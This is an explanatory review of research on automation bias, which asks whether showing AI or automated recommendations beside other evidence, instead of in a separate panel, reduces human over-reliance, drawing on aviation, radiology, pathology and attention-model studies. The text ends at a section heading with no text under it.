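# Showing AI recommendations together with other evidence or in a separate panel: effects on automation bias

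## Automation bias and the ways to arrange a display

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing other available information. Psychologists first studied it in aviation in the 1990s, and researchers have since reported it in several branches of medicine, including among doctors who use artificial intelligence (AI). Hospitals and airlines usually keep a person in charge of such systems to catch their mistakes, but a person who consults only the system cannot do this.

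Designers and trainers have tried several remedies for automation bias. One is to show the system's recommendation in the same view as the evidence a person could use to check it, instead of in a separate panel. Whether this works depends on what "the same view" means and on why people fail to use the evidence.

For example, a 60-year-old man has a routine chest X-ray before an operation. The X-ray shows a pale patch low in the right lung, and an AI program that reads X-rays labels it "pneumonia". The man has no cough or fever, and his blood test for inflammation is normal. His medical history includes a scar, seen in the same place on an X-ray four years ago, and the patch is that scar.

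The film, the blood test and the history are non-AI evidence, meaning information that bears on the decision but does not come from the AI. The case is a conflict trial because the AI's recommendation is wrong and the non-AI evidence shows it. Experimenters need conflict trials to distinguish a doctor who checks everything from one who checks nothing, since both give the same answer when the AI is right.

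If the doctor prescribes antibiotics because of the label, that is a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation despite available information that contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The doctor would make one if the next patient's film showed a small nodule behind the collarbone and the doctor sent the patient home because the program attached no label.

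Complacency is related to automation bias, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually while busy with other tasks, whereas automation bias appears in individual decisions. A doctor who gets through sixty films between telephone calls and opens only the flagged ones is complacent all afternoon, even if the program misses nothing.

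Finally, neglect means giving non-AI evidence less weight than its reliability warrants, whether or not the person looked at it. If the note about the scar were a garbled line from another hospital, and the program were nearly always right, siding with the program would be reasonable even when it was wrong. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show neglect unless we also know how reliable the other evidence was.

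### The flight-simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The researchers made the other evidence perfect and told participants so. The computer aid was a set of scripted messages, not AI in the present sense. Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the procedure.

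Eighty undergraduates took part, half of them with the aid. Each used a 14-inch monitor divided into four quadrants. In the top-right quadrant, the participant used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a drifting target. This task was continuous and took the most attention. The lower-right quadrant showed a map with coloured triangles, and the participant had to press a button on passing each one. The lower-left quadrant showed gauges, and the participant had to press another button whenever a pointer entered a red zone. The gauge returned to a safe value after ten seconds, after which the event was no longer visible. The top-left quadrant showed the aid's messages, which announced events and named the action to take.

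The eight trials, each just over eight minutes long, included 100 events that required a decision. The aid gave no message for six of these events and a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters warned the aided group about both kinds of failure. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they described the aid as highly reliable but not infallible, and the gauges as 100% reliable. Anyone who followed the aid when the gauges contradicted it was therefore going against evidence that the experimenters had described as fully reliable.

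On the six events without a message, participants with the aid missed 2.44 on average, or 41%. Participants without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. On the six wrong instructions, the aided group committed 3.92 commission errors on average, or 65%. Only one participant committed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. There is no matching figure for the unaided group, which had no instructions to obey. (In her discussion Skitka puts the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses works out at 59%.)

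On average, these participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was right 94% of the time. Errors were more closely associated with a feeling that the aid had taken over the job. Agreement with statements such as "the AMA [automated monitoring aid] allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events" correlated at 0.66 with commission errors. Participants completed the questionnaire after the flights, so they may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves, but the correlation suggests that telling people a system is fallible will not do much on its own.

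The aid raised average performance but also produced errors that people working alone hardly ever made. Across all 100 events, the aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided group 83.68. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is plainly true of the events where the aid failed but not overall.

The gauges were on the same monitor as the messages, directly underneath them, so nobody had to open another window or turn round to discover that an instruction was wrong. But the messages had their own panel right beside the joystick task, while the gauges lay diagonally across the screen from it. Skitka and colleagues did not vary the positions, so we cannot tell whether the layout contributed to the errors. The experiment does show that having everything on one screen is not enough to prevent such errors.

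### How large the effect is with AI

In the best-known study with medical images, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which were practice, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80–82% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

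The experimenters chose the incorrect suggestions themselves, so the result describes the radiologists rather than any particular product, and it still applies now that software has improved. Its weakness is that it only compares films with correct and incorrect suggestions, so it does not show how many of those with incorrect suggestions the same radiologists would have misread without any suggestion.

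*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller number from pathology. In the study, 28 experts, nearly all of them practising pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Each expert judged 20 images without AI and then, two weeks later, judged the same 20 with a prediction from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and noticeably wrong on the others. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen for half of the images.

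Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (7%), an expert who had been right alone was wrong after receiving incorrect AI advice. In another 29, an expert corrected an earlier mistake after receiving correct advice. Average error also fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

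The two studies don't show that automation bias shrank between 2023 and 2026, or that pathologists resist it better than radiologists, because their figures measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues report accuracy on only the films where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues divide their error count by all assisted judgments, including the many in which the AI was right and the error could not occur. In the flight experiment, the same 3.92 commission errors are 65% of the six wrong instructions but only about 4% of the 100 events.

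The two studies also count different errors. In the mammography study, every wrong grade on a misleading film lowers the score, even if the radiologist would have got it wrong without the AI. The pathology study counts only judgments that were right before the AI's advice and wrong after it. It therefore leaves out experts who were wrong alone and stayed wrong with the AI's encouragement. It also leaves out a change from 60% to 40%, because both estimates are above the threshold, while a change from 27% to 24% can count as a full reversal. Some of the 38 reversals may only reflect the normal variation between a person's repeated estimates, because the study had no second round without the AI for comparison.

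A separate analysis by Rosbach and colleagues better shows how much the advice moved people. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44. So the AI generally pulled estimates towards its prediction, and the 7% counts only the cases in which this made a correct estimate incorrect. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. There were 19 harmful reversals in each condition, but those made under the countdown were further from the truth. Whether a weight of 0.44 amounts to neglect is debatable, since Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight of about one half is rational for independent and well-meant advice.

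Medical evidence on this point is thin. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors working with AI and concluded that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The evidence of benefit is firmer for some tasks. In a randomised Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. A remedy for automation bias that also led doctors to ignore good advice would therefore lose some of this benefit.

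### Four ways to arrange the screen

None of the experiments above compared one layout with another. Comparing layouts requires defining them first, because designers use "integrated" for several different things. The X-ray of the man with the scar can appear in four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the AI's output stands | The X-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | In its own panel, screen or object, apart from the non-AI evidence | A results window contains the word "pneumonia". The film, the blood test and the history are in other windows. |
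| Adjacent | Side by side with the evidence in one view | One view holds the film, the label "pneumonia", the blood result and the line about the old scar. |
| Overlaid | On top of the image or scene that the person is judging | A red outline marked "pneumonia" surrounds the pale patch on the film. |
| Merged | In a property of the evidence itself | A bar gives the blood result by its length. The bar is short, as in a healthy person, but it is red because the AI's verdict is pneumonia. |

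The adjacent, overlaid and merged displays are all integrated displays, but each affects the doctor's reading of the evidence differently. An adjacent display leaves the evidence unchanged, and the doctor can read the film and the label in either order or cover one with a hand. An overlaid outline draws the doctor's eye to a patch they might otherwise have missed, but it also covers some of the film and marks one region as the place to look. In the merged display, the doctor cannot read the length of the bar without seeing its colour, even when the two disagree, as they do for this patient.

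An overlaid outline is a separate object with its own position and shape, so the software could draw it elsewhere or leave it out. In a merged display, the red is part of the bar and has no position of its own. The difference can look slight because both displays put colour where the evidence is.

Integration also describes how a recommendation is displayed with one particular piece of evidence, not the screen as a whole. In the overlaid version of our case, the verdict appears directly on the film, but the doctor may still prescribe the antibiotics because the decisive fact is in the history, which is in another window. A vendor could truthfully call that product integrated, so anyone assessing such a claim has to ask which evidence appears with the verdict and whether that evidence would expose a mistake.

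Actual systems often mix the arrangements. The flight simulator counts as a separate display because the aid had its own quadrant, but the separation was slight, with the gauges just below. The interface that Rosbach and colleagues built showed a predicted percentage, some example images as an explanation, and a visualisation of the cells that the model had detected. They left out the clinical background that a pathologist would normally have, so the tissue image was the main evidence an expert could use to check the prediction.

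### Three forms of neglect

The doctor who prescribes antibiotics for an old scar may not have opened the history, may have looked at the line about the scar without taking it in, or may have understood it but decided that the program was probably right. The prescription is the same in each case, so researchers need other measures, such as eye tracking or questions asked afterwards, to tell which happened.

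These differences matter to a designer. If the doctor did not look, an adjacent display may well help, because it puts the line about the scar in view. If the doctor looked without taking it in, moving the line closer may achieve nothing, because it was already in view. The display would have to make the contradiction itself conspicuous, for instance by placing the old film next to the new one. A doctor who took in the evidence but gave it too little weight has no problem with the layout, but lacks a reason to trust the history over the program, such as knowing how often the program mistakes scars for pneumonia.

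Skitka tried to find out which of these caused the commission errors in the simulator. She gave students written scenarios that stated both the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings, so they didn't have to look for either. In one scenario, an airliner has begun to handle badly and smells of smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. After confirming that the 70 students understood this, she had them choose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

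On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), students averaged 0.01 in the aircraft scenario. They averaged −0.01 in a scenario about a car with a possible engine fault and 0.04 in one about a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. In the aircraft scenario, most students chose the source with the higher stated reliability. Skitka concluded that people who commit commission errors fail to check the other sources, rather than checking them and discounting what they find.

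The conclusion is reasonable but goes further than the scenarios allow. The comprehension check ruled out both failing to look at the information and looking without taking it in, so the result does not show which of the two occurred in the simulator. The scenarios also told students exactly how reliable each source was, which a doctor reading a hastily written history would not know, and they involved no joystick task or time limit. An average of zero can hide opposite preferences, and in the aircraft scenario individual scores fell into two groups, one favouring the computer and the other the gauges. Later laboratory experiments have linked commission errors to all three forms of neglect, including discounting information that people had checked.

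In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards whichever source recommended a shutdown, scoring 0.36 when it was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. Skitka points out that in the simulator the aid's messages generally called for an action, while the gauges implied doing nothing or doing something else. Some of the apparent deference to the aid may therefore have been a preference for action. The label "pneumonia" and a note about an old scar differ in a similar way, because only the label calls for treatment.

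Skitka also tested a small change to the display in a follow-up with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the same simulator. Half saw the word "Verify" added to each of the aid's instructions. Neither this prompt nor a second crew member had any effect on omission or commission errors. Instructing participants during training that they must verify every message made no reliable difference. Explicitly teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but omission errors did not change.

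## The argument for putting everything in one display

Rearranging the display is attractive because, unlike prompts and training, it does not depend on anyone remembering to check. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People skip information that takes effort to reach.
2. A separate panel lets a person read the AI's verdict without seeing the evidence.
3. Putting both in one display removes the effort of reaching the evidence.
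4. People will therefore neglect the evidence less.

All three premises mainly concern people who do not check the other evidence, such as a doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis of "pneumonia" and calls the next patient without opening the history.

A single display may also help people who look at the evidence without taking it in. A doctor who closes the patient's history before opening the AI's results has to remember a scar recorded in the history to notice that the AI's label conflicts with it. If both are on screen, the doctor can compare them directly.

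The premises don't cover people who have read the evidence and discounted it, so the conclusion that neglect will decrease in general is too broad.

The argument also assumes that people don't look because looking takes effort. A doctor may leave a patient's history closed because it is three clicks away, or because the last fifty histories contained nothing of interest. Moving the history into view removes the clicks but doesn't make it seem more worth reading.

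### Effort and the other reasons for looking

A model of visual attention called SEEV treats these reasons separately. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues have developed it since 2001 to predict where people such as pilots look while they work. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built the model into NASA software that simulates people operating complex machines. They give this formula:

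P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability that a person will look at an area of interest, such as a gauge or a window. The capital letters stand for properties of the display or the situation, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property guides attention. Effort is the only term that is subtracted.

- **Salience (S)** is how strongly an event catches the eye. Gore and colleagues score it from 1, for a change without any increase in brightness, to 4, for flashing. A display that is not signalling anything has no salience.
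- **Effort (EF)** is how far the eye has to travel. The software divides the visual angle by 90 degrees, so an instrument 45 degrees away scores 0.5, and anything at 90 degrees or more scores 1.
- **Expectancy (EX)** is how often the person expects something new to appear there, from 0 to 1.
- **Value (V)** is how much the information matters to what the person is doing, also from 0 to 1.

Value depends on the person's tasks as well as on the display. In an example by Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 for a pilot, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The instrument that shows speed matters only to the second task, and its value is 0.08. Similarly, a patient's history has a high value for a doctor trying to explain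 a patch on a film, but a low value for one trying to finish sixty films in a morning.

The formula shows how a redesign can reduce effort and still fail. The numbers in the following example are invented. The doctor is looking at the film and may look next at the history or the AI's verdict. Both have an expectancy and a value of 0.5. The weight for salience is 0.25 and the other weights are 1. The two scores can add up to more than 1, so the last column gives the history's score divided by their sum.

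| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Score of the history | Score of the verdict | Share for the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate windows: history 54° away, plain verdict 36° away | 0 − 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.25 − 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.85 | 32% |
| One view: both 9° away, plain verdict | 0 − 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.90 | 0.25 − 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.15 | 44% |
| One view: both 9° away, flashing verdict | 0 − 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.90 | 32% |

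Moving the history closer raises its share from 32% to 44%, but making the verdict flash lowers it to 32% again. With other numbers, the two effects might not cancel out. But a vendor who redesigns a screen may well make both changes at once, because a verdict that nobody notices is also a problem.

A long run of correct advice can have a similar effect. Suppose the history has matched the program's advice for months, and the doctor's expectancy of finding anything new in it drops from 0.5 to 0.1. In the single view with the plain verdict, the history's score falls to 0.50 and its share falls to 30%, slightly below its share in a separate window.

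In the software, an event's salience counts only until the simulated person has looked at and detected it. A flashing verdict would therefore affect what the doctor reads first more than whether they ever read the history. The order matters because a doctor who starts with the verdict already knows the AI's answer when reading everything else.

The effort term measures only eye movement. It leaves out the clicks needed to open a window and the work of reading a long note. Moving a history from three clicks away to the main screen may therefore save more effort than the formula indicates. But a dense page of notes right beside the film counts as almost no effort in the formula, even though it is tedious to read.

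The supporting evidence comes largely from aviation. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) checked a version of the model that predicts noticing against data from 25 studies of pilots who missed unexpected events. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that people can miss even a salient alert, because noticing also depends on the demands of the task and the rest of the display. SEEV predicts where people look, so even a perfect version could not predict whether a doctor who looked at the history would believe it.

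In Skitka's simulator, participants followed most of the wrong instructions even though the gauges were only a short glance away, so reducing the effort of checking other evidence may help less than expected. In SEEV's terms, the aid's good record on other events would have lowered participants' expectancy of learning anything new from the gauges.

### What a small cost did to people's corrections

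The best direct evidence about effort and AI comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an online platform for paid tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a sentence that gave a figure for a certain year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made with similar tables.

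Half the participants only had to mark a wrong suggestion as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the correct value. The researchers used the first three tables for a different comparison and scored only the last seven. Four of those seven had a wrong suggestion and three had a correct one.

In Beck and colleagues' study, participants who had to type in a value accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions, as we would expect from the argument for integration, but also more of its correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a regression controlling for attitudes, demographics and time spent found no difference. The extra work made people more inclined to accept whatever the AI suggested, though the researchers call this tendency weak.

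This supports the premise about effort only indirectly. Every participant had the table on the same screen as the suggestion, so the evidence was equally easy to reach in both groups. The researchers varied how much effort it took to disagree, which an integrated display doesn't necessarily change. A hospital system could show the label, the film and the history in one view and still let a doctor accept the label with one click but require a written reason to override it.

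All the participants had what amounts to an adjacent display, so the experiment also shows which errors people still miss with one. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those in which the AI's figure came from the wrong cell of the table, for example from the wrong year. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although the rules were printed at the bottom of the same screen.

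Deference to the AI does not explain all of these mistakes. For one table, the suggestion was correct but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants got it right. Most rejected the suggestion, so they were evidently willing to overrule the AI. The study also had no group without suggestions, so we do not know how many of the same mistakes participants would have made alone. The low figures for the difficult tables suggest that many people looked at the evidence but could not use it, so moving it closer would not have helped them.

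About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions, and those with less favourable views were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, and Beck and colleagues did not track what people looked at, so those with more favourable views may have skipped the table or may have read it and discounted it. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect.

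Small amounts of extra effort may affect people doing paid tasks online more than they affect professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while the four that found none all used experts on tasks that suited their work. The survey concludes that much of the reported bias could come from participants who had no reason to review the AI's advice properly.

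That is plausible, but the studies differed in other ways, including how hard the tasks were. The radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were experts at a familiar task, and they were still much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that a doctor with a patient to treat would be put off by the same small amount of typing.

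### When closeness helps and when it hurts

If the doctor does look at the evidence, whether it helps to show the AI's recommendation next to it depends on how the doctor has to use them. The best-known guidance is the proximity compatibility principle, which Wickens proposed in the 1980s. *Proximity compatibility principle* (Wickens and Carswell, 1995) sets it out in detail: information that a person must combine mentally should be displayed close together, and information that a person must judge alone should be kept apart.

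Closeness here includes more than distance. Andre and Wickens (1989), in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, describe several ways in which two items can be close:

- **Physical closeness:** the items are near each other in space or share a colour.
- **Similar form:** both are numbers, or both are bars, rather than one of each.
- **A shared object:** the items are two properties of one thing. On an aircraft's artificial horizon, for example, a single moving line shows both how far the nose points up or down and how far the aircraft is tilted sideways.

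Adjacent and overlaid displays bring the verdict and the evidence close in space, while a merged display makes them a shared object.

The principle's warning about closeness draws on experiments with letters. In a 1974 experiment described by Andre and Wickens, people were told to move a lever left or right according to the letter in the centre of a screen. They responded more slowly when the letters on either side called for the opposite movement, and the delay grew as those letters came closer. A label that recommends treatment could interfere in a similar way when it appears beside an X-ray that may not support treatment, although reading an X-ray takes much longer than identifying a letter.

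Andre and Wickens tested the principle by asking students to make a judgment that pilots have to make: how close an aircraft is to stalling (losing the lift that keeps it in the air). The three experiments had nine, eight and ten students, none with flight experience. Each student saw a set of dials for 1.5 seconds. Three dials showed the airspeed, the sideways tilt and the wing flap setting. The first two experiments also included two blank dials as clutter.

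After the dials disappeared, a word on the screen showed which of two tasks the student had to do. In about three-quarters of the trials, the student combined the three readings into a likelihood of stalling, from 1 to 10, using a rule learned beforehand. In the others, the student recalled one of the readings. Students did not know in advance which task they would get, so they had to prepare for both.

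The results for colour fitted the principle. In the first experiment, stall judgments were slower when the three dials had different colours than when the display had a single colour. In the second, a common colour that set the dials apart from the clutter made recall of individual readings less accurate. In the third, which had no clutter, students recalled individual readings better with different colours than with a common one. A common colour seemed to improve stall judgments in the second and third experiments, but neither improvement was statistically significant. The evidence that a shared colour makes single items harder to judge is therefore firmer than the evidence that it helps people combine them.

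Contrary to the principle, moving the three dials closer together did not reliably improve the stall judgments in any of the experiments. When there was clutter, students did best with the dials furthest apart and generally worst with them at a medium distance. Andre and Wickens attribute this to how near the dials were to the clutter, which was on average 7.7 cm away in the medium arrangement, 9.5 cm in the close one and 11.3 cm in the distant one. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, but the third experiment supports it, since the pattern disappeared when they removed the blank dials.

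These students had no automated advice, but other researchers have since tested the principle with an automated aid. All the dials appeared together for a moment, so the students did not have to open a window or decide whether to look. The experiments are therefore relevant to the second form of neglect, in which people look at information but do not take it in properly. They provide little evidence about people who never look at the information.

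For that form, they are a reason to be careful about putting *everything* in one display. A screen that combines the film, the blood test, the history and the label may also show the patient's address, insurance number and a list of old appointments. If clutter has the same effect here as it did on the students, the extra items could cancel the benefit of showing the useful ones together.

Colour can also draw attention to the wrong item. In the first stall experiment, the distinctive colours on the tilt and flap dials helped students recall those readings, but they recalled airspeed less well. Airspeed counted most in the stall rule, and its dial was the same white as the clutter. A brightly coloured verdict next to a plain grey line about an old scar might have a similar effect.

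Researchers have disputed the case for shared objects as well. *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance* (1989) reports two studies in which a plain bar graph was better than a single combined object for a task that required integrating information. This happened when the bars formed a pattern that directly showed what the person needed to know. For example, if the bars are drawn to be the same height when a machine is running normally, their tops form a straight line, and any fault breaks it. Earlier results in favour of combined objects did not replicate or generalise. On this view, putting items close together helps only if it produces a visible pattern, and a label and a line of text about a scar do not form one even when they are a centimetre apart.

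### Checking an AI takes two different steps

To check the AI's label "pneumonia", the doctor has to form an independent view of the film, the blood test and the history, and then compare that view with the label. If the label has already influenced how the doctor reads the film, their agreement adds little evidence that the AI is right.

Under the principle, the film, the blood test and the history belong together because they all bear on one question. The label should be close to this evidence when the doctor compares the two, since that makes the comparison easier. But the doctor needs to ignore the label during the independent reading, so it should be kept apart then. No single position for the label therefore fits the principle at both steps.

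Showing the AI's label beside the evidence makes the two easier to compare, but the label may influence how the doctor reads the evidence. A separate display protects against this only if the doctor opens the evidence first, and it makes the comparison easier to skip. The better choice depends on what is going wrong. If doctors are not opening the history at all, a reading influenced by the label is probably better than none, so there is a good case for showing the two together. If they already read everything but tend to see what the label leads them to expect, moving the label closer could make matters worse. A designer can also keep the label off the screen until the doctor has recorded a first judgment, then show it beside the evidence.

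## Moving the evidence to where people look

Putting everything in one display moves the evidence closer to where the person is looking and places it beside the AI's recommendation. In the 1990s, aviation psychologists tested the effect of location alone by moving gauges that a computer was monitoring from the edge of the screen to the centre, where people were already looking. If people skip evidence mainly because reaching it takes effort, the move should have helped them notice when the computer missed something.

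### Three tasks on one screen

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants did two tasks by hand: tracking (constantly steering to stay on a target) and managing the aircraft's fuel. The computer monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions, but it missed some, which participants had to catch.

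In this task, the computer either caught a malfunction or did nothing. It gave no advice, so a participant who relied on it could make omission errors but not commission errors.

For some participants, the computer caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. Participants in the constant group noticed 33% of the malfunctions the computer missed, compared with 82% in the alternating group. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

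When watching the gauges was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. So they could read the gauges well enough, but missed failures when they had other things to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

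Position could still have played a part. The manual tasks were in the centre of the screen and the gauges were at the edge, so anyone steering had to look away to check them. The participants who noticed 82% of failures also had the gauges at the edge, which suggests that position was not the main problem. But moving the gauges might have helped the others.

### Gauges in the centre of the screen

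Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Twelve people, none of them pilots, did the same three tasks in four half-hour sessions over two days. For six of them, the computer detected 87.5% of malfunctions, and for the other six, its detection rate alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring to imitate a complete breakdown.

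As before, participants monitored the consistent computer poorly, but not the changing one. They showed no sign of neglecting one task for another, such as the steering for the gauges. Singh and colleagues concluded that putting an automated task in the centre cannot prevent people from missing its failures.

In the experiment, the problem persisted with the gauges in a central position, but moving them there may still have helped somewhat. All twelve participants had central gauges, so any comparison with the old position depends on earlier experiments with other people. With only six people in each group, a small benefit would also have been hard to detect.

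The two groups' computers differed in average reliability as well as consistency. The alternating computer missed about 28% of malfunctions on average, against 12.5% for the consistent one, so its users saw more than twice as many failures, which could have kept them more alert. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Parasuraman and colleagues included people whose computer was consistently poor and still found worse detection when reliability stayed constant.

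Even with the gauges in the centre, participants might have watched only the tracking task and ignored the gauges next to it. Duley and colleagues (1997) addressed this by superimposing the gauges on the task, so that nobody could steer without looking at them, and still found complacency.

In the SEEV model's terms, both changes almost eliminated the effort of looking but did not change people's expectancy of learning anything new from the gauges. When the gauges were superimposed, participants were already looking in the right place, but they were paying attention to the steering.

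Other factors seem to matter more than distance. In a 1997 survey, Parasuraman and Riley listed several that affect how well people monitor automation, including workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how noticeable the indicators of its state are. A designer who cannot reduce the workload or change the software's reliability can still make problems easier to notice on the screen.

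These experiments differ from the X-ray case because the computer in the simulator recommended nothing. The researchers moved gauges closer to another task, so the results concern omission errors in monitoring. They don't show whether a doctor would be more likely to notice a normal blood test if it appeared beside the label "pneumonia". The label at least gives the doctor a claim to check, whereas the participants in the simulator had to notice a problem unprompted.

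They are more relevant to a patient whose film shows a small nodule that the program has missed. The program has made no recommendation to place beside the evidence, and the doctor already has the film in front of them. An integrated display can do little here except keep the film in view, which was not enough for the people in the simulator.

### Moving an automated task next to a related one

*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* reports a different kind of move. Eleven qualified pilots did three tasks in a flight simulation: tracking, monitoring the aircraft's systems, and finding targets. In some conditions they did all three by hand. In others, a computer took over the search for targets, and the display for that task moved close to the systems-monitoring display, far from it, or to a neutral position.

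The close position did not show the advantage the researchers had expected, given that the two displays had similar functions. Automation did help pilots track more accurately, respond faster to the monitoring task and to targets, and respond to more of the targets.

The researchers nevertheless saw some support for the proximity compatibility principle, because the close position was the only one in which pilots both performed better and had a lower workload. This support is weak, because an improvement in one position but not in another does not establish that the positions differ, and with eleven pilots such a pattern can easily arise by chance.

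The published summary also mentions no automation failures. If the computer always found the targets, pilots who ignored its display would have done as well as those who checked it. The experiment may therefore show something about convenience, but it does not test whether a better position would stop people from relying on the computer when it is wrong.

### Keeping the gauges in place and changing what they show

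Another group of cockpit researchers changed the information in the engine display instead. NASA developed the Engine Monitoring and Control System (E-MACS) to show pilots directly whether an engine was healthy. *Evaluation of Advanced Displays for Engine Monitoring and Control* (Summers, 1993) compared E-MACS with the conventional display of an MD-11 airliner and with a third design.

The conventional display has a vertical strip for each measurement, such as exhaust gas temperature or compressor speed, which turns amber or red when the measurement passes a limit. But a value can be within its limits and still be wrong for the current throttle setting, altitude and air temperature. To notice this, the pilot has to know the correct value or compare the value with those for the other engines.

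E-MACS makes this comparison for the pilot. A computer model of the engine estimates what each measurement should be, and the display shows the difference between the estimate and the actual value as the height of a column. The column turns amber when the difference is between 10% and 15%, and red above that. It also starts to change when a measurement approaches a fixed operating limit, even if the measurement matches the estimate. A number beside each column gives the actual value. The automated judgment sets the column's height and colour, so E-MACS is close to a merged display.

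The third design, called display by exception, uses the same model but normally hides most engine measurements. When a measurement differs from its estimate by more than 10%, all the measurements for that engine appear in their conventional form. Each has a green mark at the estimated value, and the strip for the deviating measurement turns amber.

Twelve pilots flew with all three displays in a cockpit simulator. Nine were active airline pilots, two worked for the US aviation regulator, and one was a test pilot for the manufacturer. The researchers introduced eight engine faults, two each during engine start, takeoff, climb, and the move to cruising height. One fault was a slow loss of oil, at a quart a minute, which set off no alert and left every other measurement normal. The test conductor sat in the co-pilot's seat but did not point out any problems.

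Pilots detected and responded to faults faster with both new displays than with the conventional one. The displays did not affect how well pilots flew or their perceived workload, and most pilots preferred the new designs. All three displays used the same pair of cockpit screens, so the improvement came with a change in what the screens showed, without moving the engine information to a new part of the cockpit.

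E-MACS looks more promising than moving gauges, but Summers did not test complacency. Eight flights in each set of nine had an engine fault, so pilots had good reason to keep looking for one. In the complacency experiments, participants had to stay alert while a computer handled most of the malfunctions. An alert pilot's speed with E-MACS is not evidence of what the same pilot would notice after months without a fault.

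Half of the flights with faults after engine start used automatic throttles, which set the thrust for the pilot. The results did not differ between automatic and manual throttles, even though pilots with less to do might be expected to watch the engines less closely. But the flights were short and nearly all of them had a fault, so pilots had little chance to become complacent.

Another limitation is that the same model simulated the engines and estimated the correct values. The researchers produced faults by altering the simulated engine's output, so any difference on the display came from a fault. A real engine would not match its model so closely, and Summers says that certifying the displays would depend on validating the model.

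The experiment therefore had nothing like a conflict trial. If the model had wrongly estimated an abnormal value, E-MACS might have shown a healthy engine, but a pilot could still have read the numbers beside the columns. Display by exception may work well only when the automation detects the problem. In this case it would not have shown the measurements, and pilots in the experiment could not call them up themselves.

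### What people look at, and what they take in

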